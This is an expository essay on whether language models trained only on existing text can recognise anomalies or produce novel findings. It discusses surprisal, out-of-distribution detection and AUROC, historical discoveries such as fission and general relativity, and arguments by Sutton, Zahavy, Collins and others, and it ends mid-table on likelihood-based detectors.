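# Whether a model trained only on existing text can recognise what its training did not contain

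## What it means for something to lie outside the training distribution

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in text people have already written. Researchers disagree about whether such a model can recognise something that its training text did not contain. Some hold that it can neither notice an observation that conflicts with the text nor produce an unprecedented finding. Others think that training on enough text lets it recognise unfamiliar things well enough to be useful. A third group argues that no method of detecting novelty works without assumptions about the inputs it will receive.

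Suppose a model has learned from everything in print up to the end of 1938, and someone shows it the paper that the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published in 1939. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and expected heavy elements such as radium among the products, but their chemical tests repeatedly indicated barium, which is far lighter. The uranium nucleus had split in two, and no text the model had learned from described such a thing. The model might assign the paper a low probability, write that something is wrong, or work out that the nucleus had split. It might also attribute the result to a mistake, which the chemists themselves feared. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962) quotes their worry that "a series of strange accidents" had misled them in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*.

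Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) repeat his question in *Introducing talkie* as a motive for building "vintage" models, which learn only from text written before a historical date.

### Next-token prediction and surprisal

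Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) points out that tokens typically do not line up with words or any other unit a linguist would choose. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token on the list. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network to raise that token's probability. Pretraining, the first stage of training, repeats this process, called next-token prediction, across a large unlabelled corpus, often trillions of tokens long. To produce text, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats.

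The corpus is a finite set of documents. The training distribution is the statistical pattern those documents were sampled from, and the model's probabilities estimate that pattern. The model can therefore assign a probability to a sentence that appears in none of the documents.

Surprisal turns such a probability into a measure of how unexpected a piece of text was. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) traces the quantity to Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948. For a single token,

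surprisal = −log₂ p(token | preceding tokens),

and the unit is the bit. A token with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit. A token with probability 1/1000 carries about 10 bits, because ten halvings of 1 give 1/1024. Probabilities multiply along a text, so surprisals add: if a token of probability 1/2 follows the one of probability 1/1000, the pair has probability 1/2000 and carries about 11 bits. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers take an average. *CIG* (2026), a study of deliberative dialogue, averages over the tokens of an utterance, while Levine and colleagues report bits per byte of text.

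### Four senses of "outside"

In the simplest sense, a string of words lies outside the training distribution if it appears nowhere in the training corpus. Anyone who has the corpus can check this. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that does so for OLMo, a family of models with open training data. Within seconds, it finds parts of a model's answer that match a training document word for word. Outsiders cannot run this search on many other models because the companies do not release the training data.

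Many sentences are missing from a model's training data, and most of them are unremarkable. "My aunt left her green umbrella at the dentist's in Tromsø" has very likely never appeared in print, but it contains no notable idea. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) measured how many n-grams (runs of n consecutive units of text) in a model's output were missing from its training data. Models produced fewer new n-grams than human writers did for runs longer than four units, and more for shorter runs. This method measures copying fairly well, but originality much less well. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in short passages of fiction, some from the *New Yorker* and some by language models. The researchers scored each expression's rarity from counts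 in training corpora of 2.6 and 4.2 trillion tokens. For the rarest quarter of expressions, the writers did not call the expression creative in about 91 percent of their judgments. One of the rarest, from GPT-5, was "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". About a quarter of the expressions that the writers did find creative were more familiar than average. Literary creativity differs from scientific novelty, but counting strings has the same problem as a measure of either.

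A language model's probabilities measure how closely a sentence resembles the training text, so a sentence can be absent from that text without being improbable. In 1957 Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. He assumed that neither sentence had ever occurred in English, and concluded that any statistical model would have to reject both "on identical grounds" (quoted in Pereira 2000). Fernando Pereira later fitted a simple Markov model, which predicts each word from what immediately precedes it, to newspaper text. Under this model, the reversed sentence was about 200,000 times less probable than the grammatical one, according to the encyclopedia article *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*.

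*Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) reports only moderate correlations between a metaphor's surprisal and how novel readers found it. Critics of detectors have more basic objections to using probability as a novelty score.

Engineers usually call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when its source or pattern differs from that of their reference data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines OOD detection as identifying inputs that differ from the training distribution, and sorts the cases by distance. A vehicle is far-OOD for a detector trained on animals, while a new dog breed is near-OOD for one trained on other breeds, because it differs only slightly from the reference.

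Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors for language models compare each new input with a reference set, a sample of normal inputs that is seldom the pretraining corpus. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) try to detect requests that fall outside the job a company has given its chatbot. For their far-OOD test, the normal inputs came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of internet discussion posts, and the OOD inputs came from other datasets, including film reviews. For near-OOD, they split single datasets by topic or intent, so that both sides shared a style. They studied Google's Gemma 2, whose pretraining data very probably included thousands of film reviews. "Out-of-distribution" here therefore means unlike the reference set, and tells us almost nothing about what the model was trained on. Shaheen and Mendelson concede that training on web-scale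 text has blurred the boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs.

It takes some contrivance to get an input that is clearly outside the training distribution. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers train a small model from scratch, letter by letter, on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typing errors. They then give the model stories with misspelled words. Typos are outside this model's training distribution, even though they are nothing like scientific discoveries.

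The remaining sense, which applies to the uranium case, is the scientific anomaly, an observation that contradicts what accepted theory predicts. Kuhn describes it as nature having "violated the paradigm-induced expectations that govern normal science", a paradigm being the body of theory, methods and standard examples that a field takes for granted. His usage is a little wider than the definition above, since it includes X-rays, which contradicted no theory when Wilhelm Roentgen discovered them in 1895. They did violate what physicists expected of their cathode-ray equipment, so badly that Lord Kelvin at first called them a hoax.

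An anomaly need not look odd on the page. In an invented but realistic case, a thirty-token sentence reports that the product of the uranium experiment behaves like barium. The sentence overturns a piece of nuclear physics, but it is written in ordinary journal prose and comes from the same kind of source as thousands of other chemistry papers. Suppose its tokens would carry 3 bits each on average if it said "radium", for a total of 90. If "barium" carries 10 bits instead of 3, the total rises to 97 and the average to about 3.2. A rare surname or a misprint could cause the same increase.

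Concept shift, an idea from the engineering literature, is closer to the uranium case than typos or film reviews are. Yang and colleagues use the term for a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. They separately give the example of a model trained before 2023 that is asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. The question is ordinary, but the model may still favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. In the uranium case, the accepted answer had to change even though nature had not, and nothing in the wording of the question would have shown this.

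Kuhn adds that an anomaly shows up only against a background of expectation, and that more precise expectations make anomalies easier to detect. Someone who knows no nuclear chemistry sees nothing strange in barium. A model that has learned a field's literature has at least some of the background needed to notice an anomaly.

### How researchers score a detector

Most studies of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen OOD input a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three normal texts score 2, 3 and 5, and three OOD texts score 4, 6 and 7. The OOD text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except the pair with scores of 4 and 5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector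 gives 1.0.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not determine where to set the detection threshold, and a detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. One early version of Shaheen and Mendelson's detector averaged 0.92, but at a threshold low enough to catch 95 percent of the OOD texts, it also flagged about 39 percent of the normal ones. That might be tolerable for routing customer requests. If the same rates held for a thousand laboratory reports with one real anomaly among them, the detector would have a 95 percent chance of catching the anomaly and would also flag about 390 ordinary reports.

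### Scoring, reporting and explaining

"Recognise" covers three abilities, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

A system can give an unusual input an unusual score, such as surprisal or a quantity that a researcher computes from the network's internal activations, without the model writing anything about it. But an unusual input can also get an ordinary score. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both ran the standard test for "the goodness of air" on the gas we now call oxygen. They mixed two volumes of the gas with one of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what was left. The new gas left about one volume, as ordinary air did, so both men identified it as a form of air. Much later, Kuhn recounts, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found almost nothing left, which showed that the gas was unusual.

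Reporting that an input is unusual is a further step after detecting it. At least one other investigator saw Roentgen's screen glow before Roentgen did anything with it, but did not report it and discovered nothing. For a language model, reporting means telling the person who asked that something is odd. A model may also write that a result is surprising because papers often describe results that way, even when its score shows nothing unusual.

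Explaining something new is a further step after noticing it. For Kuhn, discovery requires recognising "both that something is and what it is", and in his examples the second came later or not at all. Roentgen needed seven weeks of work after he saw the first glow. Hahn and Strassmann reported the barium but could not bring themselves to accept what it implied. Priestley collected the gas in 1774 and never accepted Lavoisier's account of it.

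A 1949 psychology experiment shows people recognising an anomaly in stages. Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards for very short times and included false ones, such as a red six of spades. At the shortest exposures, people named the false cards as normal ones without hesitation. With longer looks, they began to say that something was wrong with the card but couldn't say what. Most then identified the false cards, sometimes suddenly. But even at forty times the exposure people needed for normal cards, more than 10 percent of the false ones went unidentified. The experiment did not directly measure how unfamiliar each card was to the person seeing it. With a language model, a researcher can often take such a score directly and compare it with what the model writes.

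### Which systems learn only from text

"Trained only on existing text" describes a base model, which is a network that has been pretrained but not trained further. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and everything in the model comes from the corpus and the training procedure.

The description "trained only on existing text" does not fit the systems that most people use. After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on example answers and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward may come from people's ratings or from a program that checks whether an answer is right. Yang and colleagues also describe models that take in images as well as text, and set-ups that fetch documents while the model is answering. Other set-ups let the model call software tools. These additions bring in information that was not in the pretraining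 text, such as raters' preferences, images, the outcomes of the model's own attempts, and documents from after its knowledge cut-off (the date after which its training includes no text). So if a deployed system finds something new, training on text may not be the only reason, and a deployed system might succeed where a base model fails.

Modern influences are hard to keep out of a model, even one designed to exclude them. Levine and colleagues trained the base version of talkie, a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text, with the end of 1930 as the intended cut-off. For the conversational version, they took example exchanges from sources such as etiquette manuals and cookbooks. But they also used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers, and generated further training material from its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier,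 smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles after reinforcement learning.

In a base model, a token's probability is an estimate of how likely that token was to come next in text like the model's training data. Further training with reinforcement learning from human feedback shifts the probabilities towards answers that raters like, and Yang and colleagues warn that this makes the model's uncertainty harder to estimate. A surprisal of 10 bits may therefore not mean the same thing for a deployed chatbot as for a base model.

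## The view that text alone cannot yield or recognise the unprecedented

Researchers who think text is not enough disagree about what is missing. Their candidates include bodily experience, membership of a scientific community, the ability to run experiments, and a way for the model to test its own output. Most of their arguments concern invention, and only some also imply that a model could not notice an anomaly in what it reads.

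### Novelty without evaluation

In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded talk from 2026, Richard Sutton tells an old joke about a reviewer who calls a researcher's work both novel and good, but adds that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks the joke fits most generative AI.

Sutton describes discovery as three steps: trying many things (variation), seeing which of them work (evaluation) and keeping the best (selective retention). A language model can do the first, because it picks tokens partly at random. But a model that has only learned to imitate examples can't evaluate what it writes while it is running, so a good new idea may appear and then be lost because nothing selects it. Sutton concludes that no output is both good and new, because what is good comes from the data and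 what is new comes from chance.

Sutton exempts any system that has an evaluation step. His examples include AlphaGo, the Go program whose move 37 surprised expert players; AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that software can check; and Claude Code, a programming tool built on a language model. A person who asks for twenty pictures and keeps the best one also supplies the evaluation step. Sutton acknowledges that developers have extended some language models beyond imitation, so his argument applies fully only to base models.

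The claim that no output is both novel and good is too strong. A verifier, meaning a test outside the language model such as a proof checker, can only accept or reject what the model has already written. If one of the model's ten thousand attempted proofs is new and valid, it was new and valid before anyone checked it, but the model had no way to tell it from the other 9,999. Sutton would probably reply that creativity includes recognising the value of what one has produced. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes his argument one about recognition. Recognising the value of the model's own output also differs from noticing that a report of barium is strange.

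A base model does have some means of evaluation. It can compute the probability of its own sentences, though this is higher for text that resembles the training text and would tend to penalise an unusual idea. It can also write a critique of a draft. Sutton's argument depends on those critiques being of little use for picking out good new ideas, and he offers no measurements of this.

AlphaFold, another program on Sutton's list, is harder to reconcile with his view. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains that it learned from large databases to predict a protein's folded structure from its amino acid sequence. That is learning from examples, which Sutton says cannot lead to discovery. AlphaFold does not test structures on real proteins and keep the ones that fit. It estimates its own accuracy, but it learned to do that from known structures too. Yoav Goldberg, a natural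 language processing researcher, objects that Sutton's contrast between AlphaFold and language models depends on a narrow definition.

The objection seems right. If AlphaFold's structures for unstudied proteins are both new and correct, then learning from examples can sometimes produce results that are both. The relevant difference may be that AlphaFold learned from laboratory measurements, while language models learn from human writing. Sutton made a similar distinction in an earlier interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he described language models as mimicking people. Patel suggested that a network would need a model of the world to imitate trillions of tokens of text, and Sutton disagreed.

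Researchers could test Sutton's view by having a verifier and a base model each choose from the same large batch of the model's outputs. If he is right, the verifier should find many more of the good new results, and the model should do little better than picking at random. This test is easiest in mathematics and programming, where checks are quick. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* points out that nobody knows how far evaluation loops can extend beyond such testable tasks.

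### General relativity and the missing error signal

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues from the history of general relativity. Zahavy borrows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of white beans. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag, then these beans are white. Induction infers the rule from many beans drawn from the bag. Abduction infers, from a puzzling observation, a hypothesis that would explain it. If we find some white beans, and all the beans in that bag are white, then perhaps these came from it.

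Zahavy's argument then runs as follows:

1. Einstein could not have deduced the axioms of general relativity, because axioms are where deduction starts.
2. He could not have induced them, because almost no data conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity. A program that learned by reducing its errors would have had nearly no error to reduce.
3. He reached them by abduction, and he did it by imagining physical experience, such as what an observer falling from a roof would feel.
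4. Language models have no physical experience to draw on in this way.
5. Therefore they cannot make the "jump" from experience to new axioms.

He concedes that a current model could plausibly derive the theory if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. It might even catch the mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years. In 1913 they came close to the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak, static gravity.

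Zahavy also thinks an AI system could notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations is incompatible with Newton's absolute time, much as software flags buggy code. He adds that "identifying the error is distinct from generating the fix". The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he also concedes that models can perform ordinary abduction, such as choosing the disease that best explains a set of symptoms. This concession is absent from the January version of the paper. He denies that models can perform "manipulative" abduction, which invents a cause that no existing text describes. His argument is therefore about invention rather than noticing conflicts between theories.

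Zahavy's account predicts that a model with only the physics literature of Einstein's day would fail to propose the equivalence principle, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. The same model should be able to work out the consequences if the principle is in its prompt. Zahavy expects more from "world models", simulated environments where a system can intervene, for instance by cutting the cable of a lift. The first prediction is close to the test Hassabis proposed.

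The second premise depends on how one interprets the case of Mercury. The planet's elliptical orbit slowly turns, and Newton's theory left about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) of that turn per century unexplained. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the discrepancy is less than one ten-millionth of the angle it travels. A program that minimised its average error over all planetary positions would lower that error almost not at all by correcting the discrepancy.

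Astronomers thought the discrepancy real enough to propose an unseen planet, Vulcan, as its cause, rather than averaging it away. The error signal was small, and they fitted it into the existing theory. This was abduction in Peirce's sense, the same kind of reasoning that had led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Zahavy suspects that an AI system built to compress data would also have added a planet. He may be right, but then the system would have done about as well as the astronomers, who had no trouble detecting the anomaly but explained it wrongly.

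Mercury also mattered later, as Zahavy's own history shows. By the summer of 1915 Einstein knew that his 1913 theory gave the wrong orbit, and on 18 November he announced that his revised equations gave the right one. The anomaly helped him reject the earlier theory and gain confidence in the revised one, which is what Sutton means by evaluation. But it did not give him the equivalence principle in 1907. So Zahavy's second premise holds for the origin of the idea, but much less well for the whole discovery.

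The equivalence principle grew out of a fact that produced no error at all. Mass has two roles in Newton's theory. Inertial mass, *m*ᵢ, measures how hard a body is to accelerate, and gravitational mass, *m*₉, measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. For a falling body with acceleration *a* in a field of strength *g*,

*m*ᵢ*a* = *m*₉*g*.

If a body's inertial and gravitational masses are equal, they cancel and every body falls at the same rate. Experiments had confirmed the equality to about one part in a billion by Einstein's time, but Newton's theory did not explain it. Einstein took the coincidence as a clue. A detector that looks for improbable text would miss it, because physicists had been writing for centuries that all bodies fall alike. This part of Zahavy's case bears most on recognition, because it shows that some important oddities are familiar facts nobody has explained, and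 surprisal is a poor tool for finding them.

The argument has a gap, however, because the near-zero error in its second premise belongs to an imaginary program that fits measurements of moving bodies, while a language model's training error comes from predicting text. The physics literature before 1915 discussed Mercury and the experiments that had failed to detect the ether, the medium supposed to carry light. A model could learn from those discussions that something was unresolved, even if its error on planetary positions were tiny.

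Other critics accept that models cannot jump but doubt that the lack of a body is the reason. In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda (2026) use the example of Max Planck, who in 1900 resolved a puzzle about the radiation from hot bodies by supposing that energy comes in units of *E* = *h*ν, where ν is the frequency and *h* a constant. He did not need to imagine a bodily sensation to do this. Balani and Panda propose instead that being wrong must have a physical cost for a system, large enough to force it to revise its beliefs. In their view, a trained network running with fixed weights incurs no such cost, however large the network is. This claim concerns inference and does not address training, when errors do change the network.

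*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tries to make the dispute measurable by dividing the jump into four steps and testing the first two. It tests whether a model can abandon its usual answer when stated constraints rule that answer out, and then produce a correct one. Several models could, but the researchers gave them the constraints, which Einstein had to find for himself.

Peirce's three categories may be too few. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that none of them alone accounts for new mathematics. Zahavy limits his proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences.

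### Theories that run ahead of the data

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that a language model learns from the past and reproduces its patterns, while people can hold a causal theory against the available evidence and then run experiments that create new evidence. Their main example is powered flight, which prominent scientists thought impractical not long before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The Wrights believed otherwise, divided the problem into parts such as lift and steering, and tested their solutions. Felin and Holweg conclude that prediction from existing data cannot replace this kind of reasoning, though they accept that such prediction works well for routine decisions.

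Asimov Press gives radio as a similar example. Maxwell replaced a collection of separate laws about electricity and magnetism with a few equations, which implied waves that nobody had yet detected. A program trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted them all perfectly without ever discovering radio. Zahavy is warier of simplicity as a guide, because Einstein spent years on more complicated theories before he reached an elegant one. But he agrees that fitting the data well is not enough.

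Felin and Holweg extend their argument to recognition with a thought experiment about a language model trained on everything published up to 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. They expect the model to favour the older view over his claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, because the older view appeared in most of the texts.

This is plausible as a prediction about the model's default answer, but weaker as a claim about what the model could recognise. A language model predicts the next token from the text in front of it, so given the first half of a page by Galileo, a good model should assign a fairly high probability to a Copernican second half, whatever most other books said. It is harder to say whether the model could also tell that Galileo had the better argument, and the number of books on each side does not settle that question.

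The point about experiments is stronger. A base model cannot build a glider or measure its lift, but it can describe an experiment for someone else to run, and a system with laboratory tools could run one itself. Like Sutton's argument, this one is strongest against a model working alone.

### What practitioners have not written down

In his September 2026 article *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins argues that a language model cannot make a genuine scientific discovery. Scientists at a research frontier meet problems that nobody foresaw, and they need new language to describe them. That language develops within a group working on the problem together. A language model can imitate the group's members by analysing what they have published, but it takes no part in their work.

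He makes a large exception for closed domains, such as mathematical problems and protein folding, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed. There, computers can find things that people have missed or lack the stamina to find. He is less impressed by BACON, a program from the 1980s that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler first had to decide what counted as data.

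*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) applies the argument to recognition. Collins had earlier sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors. One remarked that the author "knows how to write a scientific paper", but the group still identified the paper as fringe work and decided not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and the paper belonged to a tradition of attacks on relativity that physicists had long ago stopped taking seriously.

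Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to other physicists in closed groups that language models cannot join. A model has to rely on the statistics of written text instead. New ideas barely appear in that text at first, so judging them by those statistics would "rule out all innovation, especially radical innovation, from the outset".

This addresses a problem that an anomaly detector would face, because many papers are unusual and only a few deserve attention. But several of the physicists' reasons leave traces in writing, including the author's record and the journal's pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne allow that a model might reach similar judgements from those traces. A detector could also treat a low probability as a reason to look more closely at a paper rather than reject it. The physicists can also make mistakes when they filter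 papers. One of them volunteered that he knew about "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein", and the study did not measure how often experts miss one.

Their history of an early type of gas laser is stronger evidence that text leaves things out. Builders who worked from circuit diagrams naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This shortened a connecting wire and made success possible, but the reason became widely understood only later. A model could not have read about the need for a short wire until someone wrote it down. The example does not show that a model would miss the wire's importance if a report mentioned it.

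Collins and Thorne also use the Monty Hall puzzle to predict how models' mistakes will be corrected. In the puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning. In 2023 Colin Fraser published a "dumb" variant that ChatGPT got wrong, but about a year later language models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to new human writing about the puzzle or to corrections by developers, rather than to better reasoning. They then invented another variant, on which models and people gave very different answers, and predicted that models would soon match people's answers for the same reasons.

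They call the underlying fault overshadowing. So much text repeats the standard answer that the model gives it even when a small change to the question has made that answer absurd. This failure of recognition resembles that of Bruner and Postman's subjects, who identified a red six of spades as a normal card. If Collins and Thorne are right, models should go on failing each fresh variant until people write about it. Researchers could test this with variants they keep private. But an explanation that credits every success to new text or a hidden correction is hard to refute, so they would need to decide in advance which successes count against it.

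### Interpolation, extrapolation and the span of the data

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that a language model cannot go beyond what its training data spans. He describes that range as a manifold, a possibly curved surface inside a space with many more dimensions. He argues that a model can connect points on the surface that nobody has connected before, but that general relativity required a new surface. He therefore expects that a model trained on physics from before 1915 would not produce the theory.

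A simpler form of the idea is that neural networks only interpolate, which means filling in gaps between their training examples. Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun (2021) tested a strict version of it in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. Under their definition, a new point *x* counts as interpolation if it is a weighted average of the training points *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

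*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, with no weight below zero and all the weights adding up to 1.

In two dimensions, these averages fill the polygon formed by stretching a rubber band around the training points. The region is called the convex hull in any number of dimensions. A new point becomes very unlikely to land inside it as dimensions are added. A 1988 theorem shows that, when points are spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d* training points are needed to make a new point likely to land inside. That is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions, and language models represent text with vectors of thousands of numbers. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that models working on high-dimensional data almost always extrapolate, including when they perform well.

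So a model can give a good answer even outside the hull. Being outside it doesn't show originality, much as a sentence about a green umbrella in Tromsø can be missing from the corpus and still be dull. The result also doesn't refute Misra, because a manifold and a convex hull are different things. If all the training points lie on a circle, their hull is a polygon inside it, so any new point on the circle falls outside the hull even though it fits the pattern perfectly. A network that has learned the circle can extrapolate in the strict sense without leaving the manifold.

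Misra's argument is hard to test because it is hard to say where the manifold ends. If a model produced something startling, one could always say that the data had already spanned it. To make a prediction that could fail, someone has to mark the boundary before seeing the output, and training a model only on old text is one way to do that. The argument is also mainly about what a model can produce, rather than what it can recognise. A finding that lies off the manifold might be easy to notice because it is unlike the training data.

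Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, take a middle position that they call context-directed extrapolation, in which the model extends patterns from its training data and the prompt determines which ones. For example, a language model will complete the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" with 12. The usual continuation of "8 + 3 =" is 11, so the model must have picked up the altered rule (add the numbers, then add one) from the two examples. The answer 12 is neither copied from the data nor random, which is a problem for Sutton's claim that output is always one or the other.

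The ability seems to depend on how familiar the material is. Models can continue a repeated pattern of random tokens, which they cannot have memorised, but they do it less well when the tokens were rare in the training data. They also do worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10, though still better than chance. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues infer that models lack general reasoning that transfers to an entirely new setting, and predict that performance will fall when a task has few relevant precedents in the training data, even if it is logically no harder.

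Their most striking evidence comes from Blocksworld, a planning test that involves rearranging coloured blocks. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved about 36 percent of the problems, while people without special training solved 78 percent. When researchers disguised the problems by replacing the familiar words with unrelated ones, leaving the logic unchanged, GPT-4's score fell to zero, or to 2 percent with one worked example. But in 2024 Karthik Valmeekam, who led the original tests, and his colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved about half of the disguised problems. That model was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. It still did far better on the ordinary version, so familiarity mattered, but GPT-4's failure on the disguised problems was not inherent to language models.

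Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues write about solving tasks, and it is not obvious what their view implies for the uranium paper. The imagined model would find it hard to reach the explanation, nuclear fission, because its training text contained no precedent for it. But to notice that something was wrong, the model might need only the familiar chemistry of the time, which the paper itself would direct it to.

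## The view that no detector works without assumptions about what it will meet

A model that has learned the chemistry of 1938 still needs a way to use that knowledge to flag what is new. Some researchers have concluded that no detector can do this without assumptions about what it is looking for, because of the ways the most obvious method fails. That method flags any text to which the model gives a probability below some threshold, since text that resembles the training data should get a high probability and novel text a low one. The idea goes back at least to a 1994 paper on neural networks by Christopher Bishop. The researchers' experiments mostly use images, but several of their arguments also apply to text.

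### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow computes a likelihood for any image, which plays the same role as the probability of a text. They then tested it on new CIFAR-10 photographs and on pictures of house numbers from the SVHN collection. The new photographs had 3.464 bits of surprisal per colour value, and the house numbers had 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so a house number had about 3,300 fewer bits in total. Glow therefore gave much higher likelihoods to house numbers, which were not in its training data, than to new pictures of the kind it was trained on.

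The house numbers generally received higher likelihoods, so a few odd images did not cause the effect. Nalisnick and colleagues also found it in two other types of image model, and in a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. It was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the animals and vehicles.

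More recent models have the same problem. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reprints a result for a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. A detector that flags images with low likelihood under this model has an AUROC of 0.091 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, far worse than guessing. Flagging images with high likelihood instead would raise the AUROC to 0.909, but it would lower it from 0.814 to 0.186 when the normal images are celebrity faces and the out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from CIFAR-10.

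Part of the explanation is that some images are easy to predict whatever the model was trained on. House numbers have smoother textures than animals and vehicles, so each pixel is easier to predict from its neighbours. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, which studies the family of models that includes Glow, finds that these models learn correlations between nearby pixels that are not specific to their training images. *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* (2021) reports that Serrà and colleagues similarly attribute the failure to the excessive influence of an image's complexity on its likelihood.

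### Why the most probable result can be suspicious

There is also a more general reason to distrust high probability, which a biased coin illustrates. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9. A head carries −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits and a tail carries −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the average for a toss is

*H* = 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits.

This average is the coin's entropy. The most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, at only 0.15 bits a toss. It is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they account for 13 percent of results. A hundred heads turns up about once in 38,000 tries, and most people who saw it would want to check the coin.

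The typical set contains the sequences whose average surprisal is close to the entropy. For a sequence *x* of *n* tosses and a chosen margin ε, the condition is

| −(1/*n*) log₂ *p*(*x*) − *H* | ≤ ε.

With a hundred tosses and a margin of 0.16 bits, the typical set contains every sequence with between 5 and 15 tails, and about 94 percent of results fall inside it. With the same margin, that share approaches 100 percent as the sequences get longer. A hundred heads is the most probable single sequence, but it lies outside the set. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from this mismatch between the typical set and the region of highest density to explain why image models fail as detectors.

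Text can pose the same problem as the hundred heads. Suppose a faulty instrument prints the same line into a laboratory report two hundred times. After a few repetitions, a language model will usually assign a high probability to the next one, as models do even when the repeated text is a run of random tokens. This lowers the report's average surprisal, so a detector that flags only improbable text would rate it as more normal than any report without the fault.

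### Typicality tests, likelihood ratios and oddballness

A typicality test flags an input when its surprisal is too far from the normal average in either direction. It would catch the hundred heads and the faulty instrument, and does much better than plain likelihood on images of house numbers. Barkley and colleagues list the following AUROCs, all with CIFAR-10 as the normal images. Only the likelihood row comes from a diffusion model, so small gaps between rows mean little.

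| Score | House numbers | Celebrity faces | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.521 |
| Typicality test | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.548 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.064 | 0.914 | 0.520 |

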